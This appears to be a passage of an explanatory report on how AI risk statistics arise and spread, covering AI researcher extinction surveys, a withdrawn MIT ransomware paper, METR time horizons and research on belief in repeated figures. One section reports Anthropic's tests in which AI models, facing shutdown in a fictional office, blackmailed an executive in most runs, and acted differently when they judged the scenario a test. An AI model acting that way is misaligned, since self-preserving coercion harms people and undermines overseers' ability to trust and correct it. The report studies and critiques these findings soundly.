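Some researchers did stay out of the survey because of their opinions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. But Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation because she seldom answers emails from strangers asking for work. She also objected that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

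### The larger survey and its headlines

AI Impacts repeated the survey in October 2023 with authors from six conferences and journals instead of two, and received 2,778 responses, a 15% response rate. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the peer-reviewed report by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, came out two years later in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research and also gives more detail on the 2022 survey. The researchers had added a version of the extinction question limited to the next 100 years.

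| Question | Answers, 2022 | Median, 2022 | Answers, 2023 | Median, 2023 | Gave at least 10%, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes: "extremely bad" | 559 | 5% | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment | 149 | 5% | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, through loss of control | 162 | 10% | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same, within 100 years | not asked | – | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The popular claim that half of researchers see at least a 10% chance of extinction held up fairly well in the larger survey on the control question, and nearly as well on the extinction question. On the outcomes question, the share fell from 48% to 38%. Grace and colleagues write "at least" 10% in their abstract and "greater than" 10% later in the paper. Only the abstract can be right, because the median answer to the control question was not above 10%, and it would have been if 51% had given more than 10%.

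For the extinction question, the mean was 16.2%, more than three times the median, because a minority of respondents gave very high numbers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports only a mean, 14.4% "extinction risk within 100 years", and cites Wikipedia for it. It does not mention that the median was 5%, or that the question counted disempowerment as well as extinction.

Journalists drew opposite headlines from the 2023 data. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* opens by giving a 5% probability that AI will become "uncontrollable" and wipe out humanity. The 5% comes from the question about extinction, but loss of control was part of a different question, which had a median of 10%. Scientific American's headline says the survey exaggerates the risks, while the line beneath it says only that the survey "may have been biased". Nobody in the article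 shows that the answers were too high, or by how much.

Calmer headlines would have been just as accurate. Of the respondents, 68% thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, and 55% said people's concerns about AI risk come "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" from misunderstanding AI research. Yet 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. Many respondents held all three views, and 48% of the optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

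### Framing, funding and whether anyone can know

Dietterich mainly objected that some questions make respondents assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, after which almost any answer can support an alarming conclusion. The outcomes question does this, but the three extinction questions don't. Yet a larger share of respondents gave a probability of 10% or more on the extinction questions (41 to 51%, against 38% on the outcomes question), so the assumption can't explain the high numbers.

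Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it. He complained that the questions never specify how extinction would come about or what the AI would be able to do. AI Impacts says in its *FAQ* that it chose the broad wording on purpose, to include outcomes that would effectively end humanity without killing everyone. Some respondents mentioned disasters other than extinction in their written comments, so AI Impacts does not know how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction. It agrees that shortening the result to "risk of extinction" can mislead.

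Wording can also change the size of the estimates. In a study by the forecasting researcher Ezra Karger and colleagues, college graduates gave estimates of AI's existential risk nearly a million times lower when they first read examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, replies that someone who means 0.0001% and rounds to a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. She adds that, as far as she knows, nobody else has seen the effect, and that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or somewhat higher numbers. Her reply addresses rounding, but it is less convincing against the possibility that many people have no definite probability in mind and take their cue from the form of the question.

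Some critics object to the survey's funding, which Grace and colleagues disclose. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the work, and Open Philanthropy promotes effective altruism, a movement that tries to use resources to do the most good and ranks AI among the main threats to humanity. Grace answers that money for such surveys is easy to find, so there is little reason to please anyone, and that much of it goes to respondents to reduce bias. Funders could have influenced the result only through the choice of respondents, the questions or the analysis. AI Impacts has published the questions and the anonymised answers, and the critics quoted in Scientific American do not point to an error in either. The funders' interests probably help explain why a survey of this size asks about extinction.

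Dietterich also doubts that most respondents do anything like a risk analysis before they write down a number. Grace largely accepts this, but she defends the guesses because people used to claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and because governments act on some view of the future whether or not they ask anyone.

### Surveys since 2023

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) got a very different headline figure by asking a different question. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, they asked AI researchers in the summer of 2024 to name the one thing about AI that worried them most. Of the 3,718 who wrote an answer, 3% named existential risk, fewer than named malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) or misinformation (8.8%). Another 4.0% named alignment and control, which the team counted separately, although many researchers imagine an existential catastrophe as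 a loss of control over AI.

In the popular article *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, a member of the survey team, answers the title question with "Our survey suggests not". That conclusion goes as far beyond the evidence as Tegmark's, in the opposite direction. A researcher can think that AI has a 10% chance of ending in extinction or disempowerment and still name misinformation first, especially if the catastrophe seems decades away. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 86% of respondents said that AI-generated false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, so the two surveys do not conflict.

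The two teams have also criticised each other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues, at University College London, think that asking for probabilities hides researchers' uncertainty and treats them as if they could see the future. AI Impacts puts the London team's response rate at 4%, against its own 15%, while the London team reports 7.6%. The London team sent 99,516 invitations. The 7.6% counts the 7,595 people who started the survey, and the 4% counts the 4,260 who remained in the analysis. AI Impacts' 15% counts everyone who entered any answer, so 7.6% is the closer match, and AI Impacts' rate is about double the London team's, not four times as high.

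AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, but its *FAQ* lists the results as "coming soon". More recent probabilities come from smaller or more unusual groups, and they vary widely. In February 2026, 59 attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leaders in AI safety, gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* pointed out that people who think such a catastrophe unlikely seldom become AI safety leaders. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an even higher median from the audience of a Harvard event, who, before it began, answered nearly the same question as AI Impacts' respondents. That audience probably included few people with no interest in the danger.

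By contrast, Karger and colleagues asked in 2022 about literal extinction by 2100, and their panel included superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events.

| Who answered | When | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts on the same panel | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| 1,321 AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment, no date | 5% |
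| 59 AI safety leaders | February 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |
| Audience at a Harvard event | published March 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment | between 40 and 60% |

The highest median is more than 100 times the lowest. Some of that gap comes from the questions' different outcomes and time limits, but much of it must come from who was surveyed.

In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models the extinction question, word for word (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026). Their median answer was 10.0%. The middle 90% of models answered between 3.5 and 15.8%, while the middle 90% of AI researchers had answered between 0 and 70%. Kauk thinks the models probably echo what people have written, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. The researchers' median for this question was 5%,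 so the models did not simply reproduce it. Their median matches the figure that the press had made famous, though that may be a coincidence. Anyone who cites a chatbot's 10% as support for the survey may well be counting the survey twice, as happened with the ten Google searches.

### What a median can show

A survey median summarizes what respondents believe, and it is evidence about the world only to the extent that they know something about it. Their other answers give some reason to doubt how much they know. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast gave an even chance by 2047. When they asked the same about every occupation, the date was 2116, although an occupation is little more than a set of tasks. The two dates were also 13 and 48 years earlier, respectively, than in the previous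 survey, which had taken place little more than a year before.

The median probability that researchers gave for an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. They may have a stable opinion, or 5% may be what people write for something they think unlikely but don't want to dismiss. The data are consistent with both explanations.

Well-known experts are no closer to agreement. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of today's AI methods, puts it at effectively zero. Grace and colleagues note that the average of many noisy guesses can still be fairly accurate. That depends on the errors canceling out, which nobody can check here.

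The surveys show that serious concern is common among AI researchers. If worried researchers had been twice as likely to respond in 2023, the lowest of the four shares, 38%, would still correspond to about a quarter of the people invited. That refutes the claim that nobody in the field takes extinction seriously, but it doesn't show that the risk is 5% or 10%.

The comparisons that made the figure famous obscure this difference. Airlines keep records of flights and crashes, and astronomers can calculate the path of Tegmark's asteroid, so a 10% chance of a crash or an impact would be based on measurements. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that inside an AI lab, a 10% "p(doom)", an informal term for someone's estimate of the probability of catastrophe, can be "shorthand for enormous uncertainty". Grace writes that people should treat the answers as rough estimates,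 and that urgent, dedicated study of the risks is often a better response than acting on the exact numbers. Dietterich, who refused to take her survey, also wants funding for similar research.

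## Risk figures from laboratory tests and incident counts

Other risk figures come from counting events in tests or in the world, so they look firmer than survey answers. Each one is a fraction. The numerator is the number of cases that showed the harm, and the denominator is the total number of cases the researchers examined.

Suppose a security firm examines 50 break-ins and finds AI-written code in 5 of them, a rate of 10%. If the firm instead counts every break-in by a gang that has ever used a chatbot, the count for the same 50 break-ins might rise to 30 and the rate to 60%. The firm can also change the rate by choosing which break-ins to examine, for instance only those that looked unusual to begin with.

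### The 80% of ransomware attacks

Ransomware is malicious software that locks an organisation's files until the organisation pays. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, April 2025) attributed 80.83% of recorded ransomware attacks to "threat actors utilizing AI". Two of its four authors belonged to a cybersecurity research group at MIT's Sloan School of Management, and the other two worked for Safe Security, a security company.

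They describe no check for AI in individual attacks. Instead they listed gangs that they believed to use AI and counted everything those gangs did:

- attacks by eight gangs (LockBit, RansomHub, Akira, ALPHV, BlackBasta, Cactus, DragonForce and FunkSec): 2,272
- all recorded attacks: 2,811
- 2,272 ÷ 2,811 = 80.83%

A LockBit attack therefore counted as an AI attack even if nobody involved had used an AI tool. The evidence that the gangs used AI is also thin. For four of the eight, the footnotes cite general profiles by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. For Cactus they cite a security company's account of how its product stopped an attack, and for DragonForce a page about one victim. The title of the Akira source describes the gang as "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", which is after the year the count covers. Only the FunkSec source's title describes the gang as already using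 AI, and it includes the word "alleged". FunkSec carried out 74 of the attacks, or 2.6%.

Siegel and colleagues also misdescribe the denominator. They say 2,811 is the number of attacks recorded in 2023 and 2024, but a later table in their paper lists the attacks of ten leading gangs year by year. For 2024 alone, it shows 2,272 attacks by the eight gangs, 340 by the Play gang and 199 by the Medusa gang, which add up to exactly 2,811. The same eight gangs made another 2,262 attacks in 2023, so 2,811 can't be the total for both years. It is almost certainly the number of attacks by those ten gangs in 2024, leaving out all other ransomware gangs, and the 80.83% is the eight gangs' share of it.

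The paper elsewhere puts the ten gangs' share of all ransomware attacks at almost 80%. If that is right, the eight account for about 65% of all attacks, whether or not they used AI. The later table's heading describes all ten gangs as "AI Associated", so the same method could have produced a rate of 100%.

The wording became stronger within the paper itself. The phrase about threat actors "utilizing AI" describes the gangs, but the executive summary describes 80% of the attacks as driven by AI. The subtitle is "When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven". The summary also describes AI as "automating entire attack sequences", which a list of gangs cannot show.

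### How the figure spread

MIT was the first to repeat the figure. Stuart Madnick, co-director of the research group Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan, told members at its May 2025 conference that 80% of ransomware attacks were now AI-driven, according to the group's summary, *AI and Cybersecurity*. Siegel then chaired a panel that included Vidit Baxi, a co-founder of Safe Security who co-wrote the paper. MIT Sloan's website later ran an article titled "80 percent of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence", according to Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*.

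Trade press coverage followed in September. Dataconomy's *MIT Sloan* (2025) had nearly the same headline as the university's, and Security Boulevard's *Artificial Intelligence Used in 80% of Ransomware Attacks* (2025) stated that adversaries used AI "80.8% of the time". Both articles repeated an error that had already appeared in the paper's subtitle and on MIT's own website.

Some outlets added errors. Sivesind (2025), in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, wrote that the statistic "isn't theoretical" and that the gangs deploy AI agents that run whole campaigns alone. TechRadar's *Only 20% of ransomware is not powered by AI* inverted the figure and forecast that the 20% would shrink in 2025. The largest addition is in *The era of AI ransomware is bad news for everyone*, a post on ransomware.org. According to the post, the researchers found evidence "inside these attacks" of AI-written phishing emails,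 cloned voices and cracked passwords. Siegel and colleagues had only listed such techniques as things AI can do, so the post turned a general description into a finding about 2,800 cases. Mugglehead's *Eight out of 10 latest ransomware attacks are AI-powered, MIT says* credited MIT in its headline and left out the security company.

### The criticism and the withdrawal

The security researcher Kevin Beaumont called the paper "absolutely ridiculous" in posts quoted in TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025). Beaumont mainly complained that the paper labelled almost every major gang an AI user without evidence, and that the label was false for the many gangs Beaumont monitors. Marcus Hutchins, another well-known security researcher, objected that "used AI" seemed to mean that a gang was known to use AI "for anything in any capacity", and that the authors never explained how they knew even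 that. Hutchins had tracked many of the gangs professionally and was sure they did not use AI.

Neither critic published data on the gangs, so readers can only compare competing assertions about them. But the authors were responsible for supporting their labels, and readers can check the complaint about the missing method without inside knowledge.

Hutchins also pointed out that several of the named groups had stopped operating before 2023, one of them before the first GPT model existed. This is a fair criticism of the paper's examples, which include Emotet, a malware operation that Beaumont says has been gone for years, and WannaCry and NotPetya, two outbreaks from 2017. It doesn't affect the 80.83% figure, because all eight gangs in the numerator were active in 2024.

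In a passage that Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes, Beaumont overstates the case by describing the claim as one about generative AI, although the paper covered AI of any kind. More usefully, Beaumont points out that the firms that investigate break-ins find that attackers mostly get in with stolen passwords and through unpatched devices, as they did before ChatGPT.

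Several reports also quoted Google's AI search summary, which had called the 80% figure unsupported by current data. The feature generates its summaries from what is on the web, so this one adds little to what Beaumont and Hutchins had written, though Techzine described the feature as automatically checking information.

Critics also pointed to the commercial ties. Safe Security, which employed two of the authors, also funded the collaboration, and two MIT professors sat on its board, according to Techzine. A security company benefits when customers believe that attackers have new weapons. Hutchins saw the paper as part of a trend in which companies present marketing as academic research. The ties are a reason to ask how the figure was produced before repeating it, though they don't prove that anyone distorted it. The MIT name probably stopped many people from asking.

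By early November 2025 MIT Sloan had taken the paper down and left a note that it was "being updated based on some recent reviews". Siegel told reporters that its main points were that gangs are using AI more, that "we should find a way to measure it", and that companies can prepare. The second point is hard to reconcile with the paper's subtitle, which had already given a measurement.

No revised version seems to have appeared in the first half of 2026. The article on MIT Sloan's website, now titled *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense* (Church), still had an editor's note in May 2026 describing the paper as "being updated". Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan's (2026) newsletter for the first quarter mentions other new papers but no revision. It also announces a share in a €700,000 grant for a project with the University of Twente that will try to distinguish AI-driven threats from conventional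 ones, a distinction that the 80% figure already depended on.

The claim that spread was "80% of ransomware attacks are powered by AI". The count supports only the narrower claim that, in 2024, eight gangs the authors believed to use AI in some way carried out 2,272 of the 2,811 attacks by ten leading gangs.

### The figure returns as 84%

On 14 October 2026 CBS News reported a similar number in *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026). It comes from a survey for Semperis, a company that sells products for protecting and restoring login systems. The numerator has a clearer basis than the one in the MIT paper because victims supplied the answers. But the survey can't support the wording in Semperis' *Ransomware Risk Report* (2026), which says that "84% of attacks weaponized AI in some way".

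The survey counted organisations, not attacks, and 69% of respondents had been targeted more than once in a year. An organisation that suffered five attacks, only one of them involving AI, would still count towards the 84%. CBS News' headline gets this wrong, though its first sentence correctly refers to "84% of surveyed victims".

THE Journal's *Ransomware Attacks Move Beyond Enterprise Systems to Theaten Employees' Families* (2026) breaks the number down. Of the 1,200 respondents, 40% reported an AI-based attack, and 44% reported that attackers had exploited the victim's own AI systems. A company whose customer-service bot let an attacker in belongs to the second group, even if the attacker used no AI. The survey included only organisations that a ransomware attack had disrupted, so it leaves out those whose defences held.

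The figure closest to the popular meaning of an "AI attack" is therefore 40% of disrupted victims, and even that depends on victims knowing how the attackers worked, when few can tell whether a person or a chatbot wrote the email that fooled them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness* (2026) reports a July survey by another company, in which 65% of victims thought AI had made the attack more effective. The 80%, 84% and 65% figures each count something different, so they do not confirm one another.

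Investigators' accounts suggest that criminals do use AI, but mostly to speed up what they already did. *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (THE Journal, August 2026) gathered research that pointed mainly to this conclusion. *3AM Hits European Schools* (Baciu, November 2026) described an attack carried out partly by a human and partly by an AI agent, the first of its kind that the security company Bitdefender had investigated. The same day, *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure* (Poireault, 2026) reported that Britain's cyber chief thinks AI-powered malware is highly likely to feature in ransomware attacks on critical infrastructure by 2028. Both reports would be surprising if AI had been running four in five attacks since 2024.

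### Blackmail in 96% of runs

Researchers know exactly what happened in a laboratory test because they wrote the situation and kept the transcripts. The main problem with a rate from such a test is its denominator, which is the number of runs of that invented situation.

Anthropic published the best-known example in June 2025. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave AI models control of an email account at a fictional company, along with a goal to pursue. From the emails a model could learn that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon, and that the same executive was having an affair. The researchers then recorded whether the model threatened to reveal the affair. They ran each model 100 times:

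| Model | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta (xAI) | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |

OpenAI's o3 blackmailed in only 9% of runs and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick in 12%, even after the story was adapted for them.

The 96% figure means that Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in 96 of 100 runs of the same story. Results from a hundred different stories would better support a claim about the model's general behavior, and observations from a hundred real offices would be better still. The rate varied greatly when the story changed. When the researchers added explicit instructions against such behavior, the blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37%, which is still alarming because the model had just read the rule.

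Lynch and colleagues stated most of the necessary caveats themselves. They had seen no evidence of such behaviour in real use. They had deliberately removed the milder options, so that a model had to choose between failing at its goal and doing harm. They also admitted that the emails put the important facts unnaturally close together, which might make a model treat the scenario as a story in which it was expected to use the affair. In one version, they asked Claude to reason about whether the situation was real. Claude blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was in a test.

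The model blackmailed more often in runs where it called the situation real, which may worry readers. But this comparison is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment, because the researchers did not assign the runs to the two groups. Whatever led the model to call the situation real may also have made blackmail more likely.

Headlines reported the rate or the behaviour but left out most of the test set-up. TechCrunch's was "Anthropic says most AI models, not just Claude, will resort to blackmail". Fortune's gave a blackmail rate of up to 96% when something threatens the models' goals or existence, which mentions the threat but suggests that the rate would hold across threatening situations. The press was mostly responsible for the misleading impression in this case, since Anthropic had published the limits alongside the numbers. But a company that puts a chart of blackmail percentages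 at the centre of an announcement can guess that people will share the percentages.

Anthropic runs such tests because companies are starting to give models access to email and files, and it would rather find a serious failure in a fictional office than in a real one. Engineers test bridges with loads heavier than traffic for similar reasons, and they don't report the results as the share of bridges that collapse.

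Critics doubt how much the stories reveal. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, compared research on scheming AI with the ape-language studies of the 1970s. They think both fields relied too much on striking anecdotes, used too few control conditions and described behaviour in terms of human motives. Anthropic's experiment had better controls: it varied the threat and the goal separately, and found that either could be enough to bring out blackmail. The objection that the stories are artificial is harder to answer, because the researchers kept revising the scenario until it produced blackmail. That is a sensible way to find out whether a failure is possible, but a poor way to find out how common it is.

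In tests set in a fictional office that left models little choice but to fail or do harm, several leading models of mid-2025 chose blackmail in most runs, and Claude Opus 4 did so in 96 of 100. Many readers took this to mean that AI models blackmail people up to 96% of the time, which is a broader claim than the tests support.

### METR's time horizon

The research organisation METR measures what AI agents can do by themselves. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced METR's best-known figure, the 50% time horizon. A model's horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a human expert.

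To find it, METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and times them. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. A simplified version of the curve shows how this works. Let the odds of success be the horizon divided by the length of the task, and take a model with a horizon of one hour:

- a 15-minute task: odds of 60 ÷ 15, or 4 to 1, so it succeeds 80% of the time
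- a one-hour task: odds of 1 to 1, so 50%
- a four-hour task: odds of 60 ÷ 240, or 1 to 4, so 20%

A model with a one-hour horizon fails some shorter tasks and completes some longer ones. At 80% reliability, the same model's horizon is 15 minutes.

The hours in a time horizon are how long the task takes a human, and the model may finish in a few minutes or run for much longer. People often misread the horizon as the time an AI can work unattended, and others misread it as the length of any job AI can now take over. Kwa addressed both mistakes in a January 2026 note, *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, and stressed that a model's horizon can differ greatly between kinds of work.

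The experts METR compares models with are good at the type of work but new to the particular project, so a job that takes them four hours might take a regular employee one. The tasks are also self-contained, and a computer can check the results. In 2025, METR tested how much this leaves out, using 18 tasks from real open-source software projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code passed the automatic tests in 38% of attempts, but none of the code that METR's staff reviewed was ready to use as it stood.

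METR reported that the length of tasks AI can complete with 50% reliability, measured by how long the tasks take humans, had been doubling about every seven months. Many retellings omitted these two essential conditions and described AI as doubling the length of time it can work. METR's own term for the measure, "time horizon", probably encourages this mistake.

The measure has since become less reliable for the strongest models. In January 2026 METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and roughly doubled the number that take a person eight hours or more, to 31. The next month it first estimated Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, with a 95% interval of 6 to 98 hours, and warned that the measurement was extremely noisy because the model could already do nearly everything in the set. When a model passes almost all the tasks, the task length at which it would fail half the time is longer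 than any task in the set, so it has to be extrapolated from the fitted curve. Stronger models have come out since, and their estimates depend even more on extrapolation.

METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 would probably complete about half of the software tasks that take an expert new to the project 14 hours, and that the true length might be less than half of that or several times more. The claim that "AI can now work by itself for 14 hours" wrongly gives the human's working time as the AI's, and leaves out both the success rate and the uncertainty.

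## How repetition turns a figure into a belief

Someone who believes that a ChatGPT prompt uses a bottle of water has probably come across the claim more than once, perhaps in a headline, a short video and a conversation with a colleague. Since 1977, psychologists have studied how such repetition affects belief. They have also tested whether people trust precise numbers more than round ones, how much a first number influences later guesses, and which claims people pass on. Almost all of these experiments used trivia, prices, news or health risks, so applying their results to figures about AI is an inference.

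### Repetition and knowledge

People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have come across it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In the usual experiment, participants read a list of statements, often rating how interesting each one is. Later they judge the truth of the statements in a second list, half of which come from the first. On average, they rate the repeated statements as truer than the new ones.

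Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. They estimated the effect of repetition on truth ratings at 0.37 standard deviations, roughly enough to move an average participant's rating to the 64th percentile. This estimate corrects for small studies with weak results, which seem to be missing from the literature. An earlier review had found that 96% of studies reported a significant effect, a suspiciously high share. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people trivia up to 27 times. Truth ratings kept rising, though the second encounter made the most difference.

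In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015), Lisa Fazio and colleagues found that repeating a statement raised people's ratings of its truth even when they already knew about the subject. Researchers had long assumed that knowledge prevents this, so that nobody would come to believe that the Atlantic is the largest ocean just by rereading the claim. Fazio's team concluded that people go by how easily a statement reads, and search their memory only when that gives them no cue.

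*Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) challenges the earlier account by giving knowledge a larger role. In its first experiment, 198 people judged true statements, plausible falsehoods and absurd falsehoods. Repetition raised belief by 0.37 standard deviations for the true statements, 0.25 for the plausible falsehoods and 0.17 for the absurd ones. In a second experiment, with 126 students, the effect on falsehoods was too small to tell from chance. The older data fit both theories about equally well. Knowledge therefore probably weakens the effect but doesn't always remove it.

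Few people know anything that would help them judge a figure for water use per prompt. Half a litre sounds possible, but a claim that one prompt empties a swimming pool would sound absurd, and Ye and colleagues note that repetition does not reliably make extremely implausible claims more believable. Even the claim that one data centre would use a thousand times as much water as a Chilean town looked absurd only to readers who divided one figure by the other.

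This evidence comes from ratings on a scale, usually given within minutes or days of seeing a claim. A shift from "probably false" to "possibly true" is much weaker than a conviction that changes how someone votes or whether they use a chatbot.

### Precise numbers and round ones

In an experiment reported in *The power of precise numbers* (Zhang and Schwarz, 2013), 112 people saw the retail price of a DVD drive and guessed what the shop had paid for it. Those who saw $30 guessed $8.20 below the price on average, while those who saw $29.75 guessed only $4.70 below it. This is a large difference (0.82 standard deviations), though each group had fewer than 30 people. It disappeared when participants thought a computer program had calculated the price. Zhang and Schwarz attribute this to the norms of conversation, since a person who gives a detailed number seems to have a reason for the detail,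 whereas a program just prints its result.

Other work supports the link between precision and apparent competence. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* describes an experiment in which volunteers preferred advisers who gave more precise numbers. *Is the devil in the details?* (2012) tested environmental claims in advertising and found that precise numbers made a company look more competent, mainly to readers who were not sceptical of advertising, but also to sceptics who knew little about the environmental issue.

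Figures such as 519 mL, 2.9 Wh, 80.83% and Google's 0.26 mL all look like measurements, but only Google's is based on one.

But precision can also make a number less believable and harder to remember. Witteman, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2011), in *Risk Estimates From an Online Risk Calculator Are More Believable*, gave 3,422 US adults an invented lifetime risk of kidney cancer, either 2% or a nearby number with one to three decimals. The share who found the number highly believable was 7 to 10 percentage points larger for the plain 2%. Decimals also lowered the odds of recalling the number even roughly by 30 to 39%. These numbers came from a calculator, so it fits Zhang and Schwarz's findings that precision didn't help, but their theory doesn't explain why decimals reduced belief and recall.

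Most of the popular AI figures are round, such as a bottle of water, ten searches or half of researchers. The precise versions appear in reports and newspaper articles. Perhaps editors are more likely to accept a precise figure and the public is more likely to remember a round one, but nobody seems to have tested this.

A number of any kind can persuade people better than words, at least for claims about what experts think. In *Simple Messages Help Set the Record Straight about Scientific Agreement*, Myers, Maibach and colleagues (2015) showed 1,116 US adults an invented news page. Most saw a version with an advertisement about how many climate scientists have concluded that humans are changing the climate. All the participants then estimated the percentage of climate scientists who had concluded this.

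| Wording in the advertisement | Average estimate | Confidence in it (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| "97.5% of climate scientists" | 78% | 68 |
| "An overwhelming majority" | 62% | 46 |
| None (a mobile phone advertisement) | 63% | 49 |

The words had no visible effect, although they were true. Myers and colleagues point out that their more precise statements also named larger shares, so the experiment can't separate the effect of precision from that of size. The result may still help explain why "half of AI researchers" spreads more easily than "many AI researchers". The climate figure was accurate, which also shows that an accurate number benefits from this effect as much as an inaccurate one could.

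### The first number

When people don't know an answer, a number they have just considered pulls their estimate towards it, even if it gives them almost no information. Psychologists call this anchoring. In 2014 the Many Labs project, which repeated well-known psychology experiments with dozens of groups, asked some people whether Chicago had more than 200,000 inhabitants and others whether it had fewer than 5 million, both of which are true. The first group estimated 1.03 million on average, and the second 3.00 million. For the height of Mount Everest, the average estimates were 11,800 feet after a low anchor and 34,500 feet after a high one. Anchoring was one of the few effects that were much larger in the repeat than in the original work. *The Open Anchoring Quest Dataset* now collects results from 96 studies of it.

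Someone who first hears that an AI prompt uses 500 mL of water is likely to keep a high estimate even after hearing that the figure is exaggerated. They might settle on 100 mL, which is still about 100 times the roughly 1 mL implied by Google's data when the water used by power plants is included. Anchoring can also help companies, as when Google's figure of 0.26 mL looked even smaller beside the much higher estimates that Google compared it with.

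### Surprise and sharing

For *The spread of true and false news online*, published in Science in 2018, Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral traced about 126,000 chains of retweets on Twitter between 2006 and 2017, all about stories that six fact-checking organisations had investigated. Users were 70% more likely to retweet false stories than true ones, and the true ones took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people. The false stories differed more from what users had recently seen, and replies to them expressed more surprise, fear and disgust.

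This finding doesn't prove that lies in general travel faster than truth, though people often cite it as proof. The main sample came from fact-checkers, who pick stories that people dispute and seldom check ordinary true news. The team got similar results from a second sample chosen without the fact-checking organisations, but that sample also consisted of rumours. In 2021 Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander compared true and false chains of the same size and found that the differences in speed and shape largely disappeared. That suggests false stories spread in the same way as true ones but are somewhat more likely to be passed on at each step. Vosoughi and colleagues also did not vary novelty or emotion, so they could not show that either one caused the sharing.

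"One email uses a bottle of water" may spread more easily than "one prompt uses a fifth of a teaspoon" because it is surprising and a little disgusting. Repetition also plays a part. *The illusory truth effect leads to the spread of misinformation* reports that people rate repeated statements as more accurate, whether true or false, and that this encourages them to share the statements. A claim may spread best when it is familiar to the person sharing it and new to the person receiving it.

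### What polls show about AI's footprint

In the largest recent poll, *How Americans view data centers' impact in key areas* (2026), Pew Research Center surveyed 8,512 US adults in January 2026. Pew asked whether data centres in general are mostly good, mostly bad or neither for each of five things. For the environment, 39% said mostly bad and 4% mostly good. For home energy costs the split was 38% to 6%, and for the quality of life of people nearby it was 30% to 6%. More people said mostly good than mostly bad for local jobs and tax revenue. A quarter had never heard of data centres.

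Opposition is stronger when pollsters ask about a data centre nearby. Burney (2026) reports in Texas Scorecard that 65% of the 1,397 adults in a March Quinnipiac University poll opposed an AI data centre in their community. Their reasons included electricity costs (72%), water use (64%) and noise (41%). If those are shares of the opponents, about 42% of all adults both oppose a local data centre and give water as a reason. Axios' *Water joins energy as top AI flashpoint* reports that Gallup found roughly 70% opposed in May, with water and energy tied as the top concerns.

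Wording also matters in another poll from March. Verasight's *More Americans want to limit AI data centers than welcome them* reports that 53% of 1,000 adults would limit AI data centres, 25% would welcome them and 22% were not sure. But the option to limit them included the reason "because they use too much electricity, land, and water", and the option to welcome them cited jobs and investment. Respondents who wanted limits because of noise or distrust of AI companies had to endorse the claim about resources or say they were not sure. The 53% therefore doesn't measure how many people think data centres use too much water.

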